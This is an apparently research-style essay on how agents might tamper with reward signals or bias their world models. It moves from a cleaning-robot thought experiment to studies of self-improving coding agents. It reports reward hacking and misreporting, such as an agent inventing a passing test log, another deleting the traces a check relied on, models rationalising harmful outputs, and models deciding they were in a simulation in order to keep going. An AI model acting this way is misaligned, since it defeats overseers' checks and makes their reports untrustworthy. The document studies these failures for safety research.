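An agent that meets the first four will run the experiment. The last two concern whether it could then stop people from interfering.

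An invented example shows how little doubt is enough to make tampering worth trying. Suppose a robot expects to work for 100 evenings and earns 0.4 points an evening by cleaning. Taping a picture of a clean floor over its camera would instead earn 1 point an evening if its points depend on what the camera sees, and nothing if they depend on the floor itself. If the robot tries the tape for one evening and then does whichever earns more, it gets 100 points in the first case and 39.6 in the second. If it never tries the tape, it gets 40. Trying is therefore better if the robot thinks the probability that its points depend on the camera is above 1/151. With only one evening left, that probability would have to be above 0.4.

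One reply is that the designers could give the agent counterexamples by holding paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the agent can then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This explanation is slightly more complex than the previous one, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such complications could rule it out.

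Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doubts that a trained agent will care primarily about reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it. If someone rewards an AI for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its thoughts about rubbish. When the AI later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no reason to press it, and can foresee that doing so would make it care less about rubbish. Cohen responds that an agent that has to master one new video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and can interfere with that observation. Turner and Cohen could both be right about different agents. Turner's essay concerns training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a world model to plan with, so it is weaker evidence about agents that plan with an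 explicit model and infer their goal from a signal, though Turner expects the main lessons to apply more widely.

An agent could also use its own utility function to score the outcomes it predicts. *Embedded Agency* credits Daniel Dewey with this design and notes that it removes the problem of the reward signal. But someone still has to specify the function, so the intention again comes from outside the agent.

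Other designs are meant for an agent that stays uncertain. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that rates each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. For the robot, the worst predicted result is 39.6 if it tries the tape and 40 if it never does, so it leaves the camera alone.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by having it believe that a reward of −L is possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. If L is 99, a 1% chance of receiving −99 from then on cancels out a 99% chance of perfect reward. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its forecast falls to −1 or below. Mentors also explore for it, at random times that become increasingly rare. Ebtekar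 and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own planning never brings about a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Like the pessimistic agent, it never determines what its reward is for, and it is too cautious to find out by experiment.

### Reversing the stakes

A goal can be mistaken only relative to what someone wanted, but a belief can be biased relative to the evidence. One can test for that bias without knowing whether the goal is the right one. The test is to run the agent's choice of model again on the same record with its utilities reversed, so that an outcome worth u is now worth 1 − u. If M(h, u) is the model the agent adopts given record h and utility function u, an unbiased agent should satisfy

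M(h, u) = M(h, 1 − u)

If the two models differ, utility influenced the choice. Whoever runs the test doesn't need to know which model is true.

Economists have run similar tests on people. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 students charts of past wheat prices and paid them for accurate predictions of a later price. "Farmers" also earned more if that price was high, and "Bakers" earned more if it was low. The Farmers predicted higher prices than the Bakers, although both groups saw the same charts. Raising the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap.

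This result may not be reliable. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later study failed to replicate it and found a tendency towards pessimism. *Wishful betting* (Lahav and Santo, 2022) also gave people opposite stakes in the price of wheat, and found that the stakes skewed their bets but not their beliefs. A test for biased belief therefore has to measure the agent's beliefs, since its actions may be biased when its beliefs are not.

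Engelmann and colleagues found stronger evidence when people had something to lose. Participants identified patterns on a screen, and one kind of pattern could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The experimenters switched which kind was threatening, so each person faced both versions. People were worse at recognising whichever pattern was threatening, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. The bias disappeared when people stood to gain instead. So a reasoner can pass the test with one kind of stake and fail it with another. Software is easier to test than people in one respect, because two copies can start from the same state.

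For the robot, reversing the utilities means wanting dirty floors. The last column below is invented, like the other forecasts.

| Model | Total bits | Forecast if the robot wants clean floors | Forecast if it wants dirty floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B (flattering) | 40 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C (new architecture) | 26 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D (rival) | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B predicts that dirt out of sight will vanish, which would be bad for a robot that wants dirt. The next table shows what robots with different ways of choosing would adopt.

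| How the robot chooses | Wants clean floors | Wants dirty floors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total bits | C | C | Passes |
| Highest forecast | B | C | Fails |
| Fewest bits between A and D, with ties going to the higher forecast | D | A | Fails |
| Tries A, D and C in order and stops at a forecast of 0.8 or more | D | C | Fails |
| Highest forecast between A and C | C | C | Passes |

The test evaluates how the robot chooses a model rather than which model it chooses. It can therefore detect a robot that switches from A to D because of D's forecast, which the figures for A and D alone could not reveal. Once a longer record favoured D over A, a robot that counted only bits would make the same switch whichever floors it wanted.

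The last robot in the table passes by luck. It ignores the record, but C gives a robot more control over the floors and so has the higher forecast under both goals. Testing with several unrelated goals would make such luck less likely.

The rerun also has to start before the bias enters the robot's description language. If the robot has already added a short term for "dirt out of sight disappears", both runs inherit the bias and the test can't detect it. Both runs have to use the same record, because a robot that wanted dirt would have gone to different places and legitimately learned different things. Finally, the test requires replacing the utility function without changing the rest of the agent, which may be impossible in a trained network.

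### Why a convenient reading of the goal passes

Suppose the robot adopts C because it has the fewest total bits, and then has to restate its goal of clean rooms in C's terms. The choice of model passes the test, since C has the fewest bits whether the robot wants clean rooms or dirty ones. One could extend the test to the restatement by asking which reading the robot would choose if it wanted dirty rooms.

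| Reading of the goal | Best score if the robot wants clean rooms | Best score if it wants dirty rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the usual routes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of this evening's footsteps | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the robot wanted dirty rooms, it could leave one dirty route open and shut the doors to the rest, so that every step landed on dirt. It would then choose the footstep reading under both goals and pass the test, even though it chose that reading for its score each time.

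This is likely to happen often, because a narrow measurement is usually easy to push in either direction. The AI with the domes could pump air out of them as easily as in. So the narrowness that makes a measurement tempting to manipulate also helps the manipulation pass this test. If the robot finds that it could easily drive a reading to either extreme, it might have good reason to ask the family about it.

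Removing the score from the choice would not solve the problem. A robot that took the shorter reading might still choose the footstep reading, and its record would contain no evidence of the mistake, because both readings fit the record equally well. The footstep reading is wrong because the family wants to use all of its rooms, which is a fact about the family, not about the robot's reasoning.

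## Should reward have any say in what an agent models?

What the family wants from its cleaning robot also determines what the robot should model. The robot could track the pattern of the wallpaper, the neighbours' voices and every hair on the dog, but its memory is limited, so it has to leave most of the world out. It can ignore the wallpaper unless the family wants it to look for damp. An agent's goal must therefore have some influence on its model, and the views differ on how much influence to allow.

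One proposal is to let the agent's goal determine which questions its model covers, but to answer them from evidence alone. The robot can decide whether to include a variable for the dog by asking how much the dog matters to clean floors. Its wishes should then have no effect on where it thinks the dog is. Model B fails this standard because it covers the same questions as A but changes an answer. C and D meet it because they cover new questions and their answers come from the record. The first view's rule, selection by posterior probability, is stricter. Each model has to account for the whole record, including the wallpaper, so the goal can't influence even which questions the model covers.

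Leaving a question out of a model can easily amount to answering it, as with the dust behind the wardrobe. If a robot omits that patch from its model and forecasts its utility as if the flat ended there, it has in effect assumed that the patch is clean. The robot could get much of B's good news by dropping every variable for dirt it can't see, and none of its probabilities would be false.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot chooses which variables to model. Suppose that including the patch would lower the robot's forecast from 0.70 to 0.65. If it adds variables only when they raise the forecast, it will never include the patch. If it instead adds a variable when learning its value could change the plan, it will leave the patch out while it can't reach it and include it once the family buys a thinner brush. This second rule uses the value of information, as in Good's theorem, so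 it doesn't matter whether the likely answer is pleasant. While the patch is missing from the model, the robot should also say that its forecast covers only the rest of the flat.

Two robots with different goals may properly model different things, so a difference in their variables is not a sign of bias. In the reversed-stakes test, the household should therefore compare the robots' answers to the questions that both models include.

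### Models that only have to get the value right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the goal's influence much further. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on whatever planning requires, even if the resulting model describes the world badly. Planning often relies on the Bellman update, which works out how good a state s is from the reward r that follows and the value v of the next state s′:

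T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same Bellman update (the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state) for every policy and function in the set. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can swap one model for the other without changing its plans.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about everything that happens. In the invented example below, the dog always sleeps in the study, but the robot's model predicts that it sleeps in the hall or the kitchen with equal probability.

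| Where the dog sleeps | True probability | Probability in the model | Value for the usual goal | Value if only the study has to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Study | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True average | | | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average in the model | | | 0.5 | 1 |

The model is perfect for the usual goal. When a guest comes to stay in the study and the goal changes, the same model overestimates the agent's reward as much as any model could, although nobody chose it for predicting high reward.

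This fault differs from the one in B. Value-equivalent training penalises a forecast that is too high as heavily as one that is too low, so the agent gains nothing by adopting a rosy model. A model that gives the right average for v also gives the right average for 1 − v, so reversing the robot's utilities would leave the same models acceptable if the policies stayed the same. Reward determines which errors are penalised lightly, and evidence still determines the value estimate. But the distinction between questions and answers is now weak, because the only question left is how much value to expect. The model's "dog in the hall" is a step in calculating that value, and anyone who reads it as a claim about the dog will be misled.

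Adding policies and value functions to the set leaves fewer acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the set includes all of them, only the true model remains, or none if the agent can't represent the true one. In a world with three states, two actions and known rewards, three linearly independent value functions, checked under two suitably different policies, are enough to determine every transition probability. An agent with many goals can therefore be wrong about the world in fewer ways than an agent with one. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* also supports this conclusion, though it covers only environments that the agent can fully observe.

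The case for letting reward influence what an agent models is strongest when the model's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the data may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have represented one that is. In a few small tasks, they also trained models of limited capacity, some for value and others for fit, and planned with each. The models trained for value led to better results, especially when capacity was most limited.

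MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, made the approach famous. It starts without the rules of a game and learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of moves, without having to predict what the board or screen will look like. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the agent as free to invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. According to DeepMind (2020), MuZero set a new record on a benchmark of Atari games and matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. Much of what an Atari screen shows has no bearing on the score, so ignoring it would plausibly help.

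### A preference for certainty

MuZero's training rule biases a random model towards predicting too little variety, not towards predicting good outcomes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) examine this family of rules in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Such a rule draws an outcome from the model, compares its value with the value of what really happened, and squares the difference. If the model is random, the average penalty includes the spread of the model's own predictions, so training favours models with too little spread.

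Suppose the dog is equally likely to sleep in the hall or the kitchen, and those outcomes are worth 0.2 and 0.8. The true model draws the wrong room half the time, with a penalty of (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36, so its average penalty is 0.18. A false model in which the dog always sleeps in the bathroom, worth 0.6, has an average penalty of 0.10. The false model therefore scores better under the rule, even though it gives an average value of 0.6 when the true average is 0.5.

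Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the spread of its predictions and subtracting that from the penalty. The spread is 0.09 for the true model and zero for the false one, so the true model now has the lower penalty, at 0.09 against 0.10. A false model with a room worth 0.4 would have scored exactly the same as the one with the bathroom, which shows that the bias is towards certainty rather than high utility. Most systems of this kind avoid the problem because their models predict a single outcome. Even with the correction, an agent that learns its values by the same rule can still get them wrong.

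### Accuracy away from the training task

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and compared the agents' forecasts with what happened in the games. The forecasts got worse as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one the agent had used to collect its data. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a better policy has to differ from the current one. MuZero's search partly reduces the problem by favouring moves that the current policy already makes likely, where the model is more accurate.

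*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) finds the same gap between success and accuracy, but makes it harder to attribute that gap to reward. It tests DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn partly from reward, and LeWM, which learns without it. All three plan with learned internal states. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers rolled each model forward through a recorded series of actions and compared its internal state with the one it would have inferred from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks while doing very badly on this comparison. When the models had to work from images, their predictions for the pole and cart went visibly wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

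The recordings came from a policy that moved at random, so they included situations the trained controllers would seldom have met. LeWM also predicted poorly and did badly at the tasks. Much of the difficulty seems to come from estimating speeds from images, which is hard with or without reward. *World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that reconstructing observations shapes DreamerV3's internal states more than reward does. These results show that high reward is poor evidence of an accurate model, but they don't show that training on reward made the models inaccurate.

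A controlled experiment gives better evidence about what a reward signal leaves out. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built images that contained four task-relevant variables and a conspicuous distraction. A simple statistical readout recovered about 85% of the variation in the four variables from the images. After training on a single value signal, a DreamerV3-style model retained only 10% of that variation in the part of its internal state that the experiment tested. Training on all four variables raised this to 76.5%. With one, two, three or four independent targets, the model learned exactly that many variables.

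This fits the theorem of Grimm and colleagues, since each new value function rules out more wrong models. The worry applies less when single frames show the variables clearly, because Vakalis found that a model that reconstructs its observations then learns them even with one reward. A robot trained to forecast clean floors could lose track of anything that doesn't affect whether floors are clean, unless it also has to predict what its camera will see.

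Predicting more than value may even help a model predict value. In *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a study of robot control, a version of the model that predicted only value was the fastest but predicted value less accurately. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) describe a model that reconstructs observations from its whole internal state but predicts reward from a small set of readable symbols. It can adapt to a new reward defined over those symbols without further experience.

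If the family corrects the robot's goal, because it has changed its mind or misstated the goal, a model that kept only what the old goal required may lack the information the new one needs. The same loss would hamper goal translation. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes judging a model's accuracy relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes. If someone declares that set before the test, the agent can't later excuse a bad prediction by treating it as outside the model's purpose.

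### Choosing the better-paying model on purpose

Reward-biased estimation, the method that Kumar and Becker introduced in 1982, crosses the line openly by letting reward influence the answers. For the cleaning robot, one can imitate it with the score

score = −(total bits) + β · (forecast utility)

where β is the number of bits that one unit of forecast utility is worth.

| β | A | B | C | D | Model chosen |
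|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −40 | −26 | −30 | C |
| 60 | −6 | 14 | 16 | 18 | D |
| 120 | 18 | 68 | 58 | 66 | B |

The robot picks C for any β below 40, D from 40 to 100, and B above 100, even though B is about 16,000 times less probable than C. It never keeps A, because D fits the record equally well and forecasts more.

Suppose the record grows to n times its present length and each model still fits as well as before. Then D overtakes C at β = 60n − 20, and B overtakes D at β = 120n − 20. A robot with β fixed at 120 would start with B, switch to D when the record had grown by a sixth, and settle on C when the record was two and a third times its present length. In Kumar and Becker's method the weight also grows, but more slowly than these thresholds.

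*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) explains why the agent ends up acting optimally. The growing weight on reward ensures that the model the agent settles on predicts at least as much reward as the best policy would earn. The evidence ensures that this prediction matches what the agent actually earns. The agent therefore earns at least as much as the best policy, so it must be acting optimally. This method is an early example of what researchers now call optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimistic agent tries options that might be very good and learns from the results whether they are.

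Mete and colleagues also show that the total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of time. In their simulations, the method did better than two standard alternatives. But to set the weight, the designer needs some knowledge of the gap between the best and second-best policies, which is rarely available in advance.

The proof about losses also assumes that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A real robot acting on B can indefinitely avoid the rooms where B is wrong. If the evenings it spends acting on B don't count against B, the thresholds stop rising, and a robot with β at 120 will keep B permanently. Later evidence also can't correct a robot whose optimism about a short cut takes it over the edge of a balcony. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic for this reason, but it leaves good options untried.

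A robot that adopts D for its forecast has made a self-serving revision, even if the designers wanted it to. But as Hung and colleagues showed for linear bandits, an agent can explore optimistically without biasing its model. The robot could use the score with β to decide what to try tomorrow, and keep plain probabilities for what it believes and reports. The bonus would then influence what the robot investigates without changing how it judges the evidence.

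### People who gain from what they believe

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker argued in *Optimal Expectations* (2005) that some wishful thinking may do more good than harm. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief brings pleasure now, although it also leads to worse decisions. In their theory, people hold the beliefs that best balance this pleasure against the harm from worse decisions.

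A simplified version shows why the best balance is never strict accuracy. Let p be the true probability of success and q the probability that someone believes. If w measures the pleasure of anticipation and k the cost of mistakes, the benefit of belief q is

w · q − k · (q − p)²

which is highest at q = p + w/(2k). With p at 0.5, w at 0.2 and k at 1, the best belief is 0.6. The extra pleasure is worth 0.02, and the worse decisions cost 0.01. Near the truth, a small error does very little damage to a decision, while the pleasure rises in direct proportion to the error. So any enjoyment of anticipation at all justifies some optimism.

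The argument holds only if the agent values the belief for itself. The cleaning robot's utility is the share of clean floor, so w is zero and the robot gains nothing from optimism. But if designers rewarded an agent for expecting success, it would be in the same position as the people in the theory.

The theory also predicts that the bias shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. If k rises from 1 to 5 in the example, the best belief falls from 0.6 to 0.52. Mayraz's experiment with wheat prices found no such decline, but the experiment failed to replicate, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

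In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes a design in which reward has no direct influence on predictions. He proposes that people learn a model of the world from what they do and observe, while a separate process adjusts how desirable they find each part of it. He pictures this process as a small demon that edits desires to match incoming reward, without understanding what the desires are about. In his account, the outer parts of the brain learn the model, and older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem help supply the reward.

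An agent can therefore understand how its reward works without wanting the reward itself. Someone learns early in life that sweets are good, and much later that certain signals in the brain accompany the pleasure. By then the thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no surprise left to make the signals themselves desirable. Byrnes doesn't treat this as a guarantee, and expects that a weak desire for reward itself could still develop.

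The separation is also incomplete. Byrnes holds that the brain chooses which thoughts to think partly by how desirable they are. Someone could then learn impartially from every fact they consider and still end up with a flattering view of their finances, because they seldom think about their debts. Part of the reward also depends on the learned model. When someone who is short of salt thinks of eating a cracker, the need for salt comes from the body, but the expectation that the cracker contains salt is learned. If that expectation were false, the thought would be just as rewarding until the person ate the cracker. Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis about brains and a possible plan for AI, so it shows how one could separate prediction from reward but not how well the separation works in people.

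### Language models that argue for what training rewarded

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for motivated reasoning in a trained system, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. They used reinforcement learning to give a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a particular habit in each of five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending, respectively, the risky option, the safe option, the immediate pay-off and the delayed pay-off. Each setting had 230 to 238 training examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every example, and they trained it to favour the best response over the worst.

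The researchers then gave the model written principles that required the opposite of its trained behaviour and tested it on 58 to 62 new examples. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and spent more of its reasoning arguing that its trained choice was compatible with them. In one case it decided that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

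A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, giving the same score as the model in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. The most useful comparison is between the models trained to prefer risk and those trained to prefer safety. They saw the same kinds of choices but received opposite rewards, and each learned to argue its way around principles that opposed its training. This comparison resembles the reversed-stakes test and makes reward a likely cause of the difference.

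Reward mostly changed how the models handled instructions, though. The experiment did not measure whether they came to believe anything false about the world, and their written reasoning may not reflect what determined their answers. In the main version, the prompt asked for the model's preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which makes justification after the fact more likely. When Howe and Carroll dropped that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

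*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a case closer to a biased world model. In tests, Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems on the internet after being told they had no internet access. Some of the models discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and came to the convenient factual conclusion that they were in a simulation, where they could carry on with the task.

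Anthropic showed the evidence from the worst incident, piece by piece, to copies of the same model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. That supports the claim that the original model was biased, but the original had also been told it was offline, which gave it some reason to read the evidence differently. A better test would still tell the model it was offline and change only which conclusion allowed it to continue.

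The assessment doesn't establish that reward caused the bias, and some of its results count against the simplest version of that idea. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined, and the rate did not rise as reinforcement learning went on. In the model from the worst incident, it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. Part of the behaviour may also have an innocent explanation. Many of the training environments are simulated, so a model that learned impartially from them might well expect a simulation whenever it was unsure. That generalisation would then have failed outside training, much as the robot's model of the dog failed when the guest arrived. But this doesn't explain why the model from the worst incident was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

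Reward can also reduce this kind of bias. Anthropic took a version of that model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of exercises that teach appropriate limits. Some of these set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done, so finding an excuse to continue brings no reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The version Anthropic released scored 4.1.

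## What systems that rewrite themselves have done

A lower score for biased reasoning is evidence of less bias only if the model can't influence the scoring. The same problem arises for research systems that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the versions that score well. Their records are relevant to the third question dividing the five views, which is whether a measured improvement is good enough evidence of a legitimate change when the system can affect the measurement.

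These systems mostly edit the code, prompts and tools around an unchanged language model. They seldom revise a world model, so they are relevant to that kind of revision only by analogy. The closest case is in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to predict what an agent will observe. Another model judged the predictions, and the world model learned to add self-praise to them, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded. This raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules, unaffected by praise, that check whether a prediction is right.

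None of the studies applied the tests that the five views suggest, so one can only infer from the reported designs what each test would have caught.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with experiments. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the rules for picking parents or keeping the archive.

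After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Each run's best agent also improved on the benchmark that was not used to select it. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, and the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. Cheating on one benchmark would not easily produce gains on another, so much of the improvement is probably real.

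A strict outside test would have blocked some of this progress. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line. The two-gate rule would have been even stricter. Even if the run's 81 agents are treated as a list fixed in advance and each is tested on 200 tasks, ε is about 0.14 at 95% confidence. A single change would then have to raise the score by more than 2ε, or 28 percentage points, when the whole run gained 30. One way around this would be to keep unproven versions for further experiments, as the archive does, and apply the strict test only to a version that someone is about to use.

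*Beneath the Surface* (2026) finds that systems that evolve the code around a language model solve new tasks but fail some they used to solve. The rule of Cai and colleagues is meant to limit this kind of loss.

### A perfect score from a broken check

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out a tool's output without running the tool. In one case, it invented a log showing that its code had passed all its tests. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, the agent later read this log and took it as true. The agent had in effect given itself a false observation, and Sakana AI counts this among the cases in which the system hacked its reward function.

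Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. The agent's program left a trace whenever a tool really ran, and a hidden check used these traces to detect imitated runs. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks and averaged the scores. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with a partial but genuine fix. Another reached 2 after two changes to its ancestors' code, but it had not fixed the fault. It had removed the traces that the check relied on, although its instructions forbade this.

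The cheating agent scored higher than the honest one. The researchers caught the cheating because they could read what the agent had altered in the archive's record of every change. Hiding the check's code had made such cheating less common but had not prevented it. The next table gives the likely results of the five tests for both agents.

| Test | Agent that broke the check | Agent with the partial cure |
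|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | Passes, because the change removed the evidence of the fault | Passes |
| Current-model evaluation | Fails if the goal is to stop inventing results, passes if the goal is a high score | Passes |
| No steering of the conclusion | Fails, because the check now reports success whatever the agent does | Passes if the check can still report failure |
| Goal keeps its meaning | Fails, because behaviour that used to score badly now scores well | May fail, because better detection also changes how old cases score |
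| Outside test | Passes as built, but would fail if agents could not edit the traces | Passes |

The honest agent is a somewhat ambiguous case, because one strategy its ancestors tried was to delete invented results from the text. That removes some of what the check looks for, but it also stops the agent from relying on tests that never ran. An inspector who didn't know what the check was for might have trouble telling whether the deletion fixed the problem or only hid it.

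### Hidden tests and changing judges

A higher score is weak evidence of improvement if the agent can see the test it is optimising for. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' visible scores with their results on more realistic hidden tasks. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the agents' optimisations raised the visible score without improving the hidden result, and on another, 46.8% did.

Later systems have mostly kept the final test out of the agents' reach. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite the procedure by which it proposes changes, but not the rules for evaluating and selecting agents. They then used procedures that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to improve an agent that grades mathematics. In 50 rounds, the agent's median score rose from 0 to 0.63, while the original procedure produced no median gain. The agent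 started at zero partly because some of its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding the final test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used during training.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system proposed 99 rewrites of itself in eight days and selected among them using scores on data the agents never saw. It kept seven, each of which raised the average score. The final agent matched or beat, on four outside benchmarks, an agent that people had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks tested weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. On 38 separate test cases, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, though the system did not select for this reduction. The sample is small, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the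 fall. They also warn that the hidden scores are noisy, so the system may keep a version that scored well by luck and base all later versions on it.

One change in the final agent was a patch it had added to stop one task's scoring program from crashing on every case whenever a single case failed. A ban on touching the evaluation would have blocked this repair along with the cheat in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A rule requiring strict agreement on old cases would probably have blocked it too, since solutions that used to crash the program now get a score.

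A better way to tell the repair from the cheat would be to run an agent with a known fault through the changed scoring and see whether the fault still lowers its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a related method that worked by accident. One test case was impossible to pass honestly, so the agents that passed it must have read the answers. That method would not catch every problem. In another case in the paper, an agent's score rose because its wording suited the judge model, although it was no more precise at finding defects.

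In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), an agent learned to exploit a judge model that was no longer being trained, and retraining the judge reduced the problem. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let judges evolve alongside the agents. Each judge stays in place for a set period, after which a challenger replaces it only if the challenger scores higher on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. After a replacement, the system discards the results that depended on the old judge. If measured scores on the examples are within η of the true scores, the new judge can be at most 2η worse than the one it replaced.

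On a coding benchmark, this method produced an agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluation was fixed. When the cleaning robot asks for a new test, the family could use a similar rule and accept the test only if it agrees better than the old one with cases they have judged themselves. As long as the robot can't change those cases, the family wouldn't need an endless series of tests, each checking the one before.

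Bias can remain even with labelled examples. A reviewer evolved with the older method accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, though it lost some accuracy. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI-written ones.

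### What an audit found in the released records

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published runs of five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. A harness is the code that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. The paper classifies a suspect change by the condition it breaks and by the affected code's job, which may be to run a new version, evaluate it, select among versions, record results or pass information to later rounds. The robot examples in the next table are invented.

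| Condition | What it requires | How a cleaning robot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion people draw from it | Judging cleanliness by how bright the room is |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Logging a dirty room as clean |
| Procedural integrity | The agent follows the agreed procedure | Skipping a required inspection |
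| Authorisation and access | The agent stays within its permissions | Reading the family's test data |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files and states stay intact | Altering the scoring program |
| Provenance | Results belong to the right version and run | Crediting model D with C's results |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving the worst room out of the average |

A change can count as tampering regardless of the agent's intent or whether its score rose, so the audit covers careless bookkeeping as well as self-serving changes.

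To test possible auditors, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted pairs of edits in real changes. One edit in each pair broke a condition, and the other had the same apparent purpose but broke no condition. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, classified 90.4% of the edits correctly. Finding the bad lines without a hint was harder. GPT 5.6 Luna, the cheaper model they chose for the main audit, found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

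| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not available |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace rather than its own harness. The other four systems change the design of their agents or workflows.

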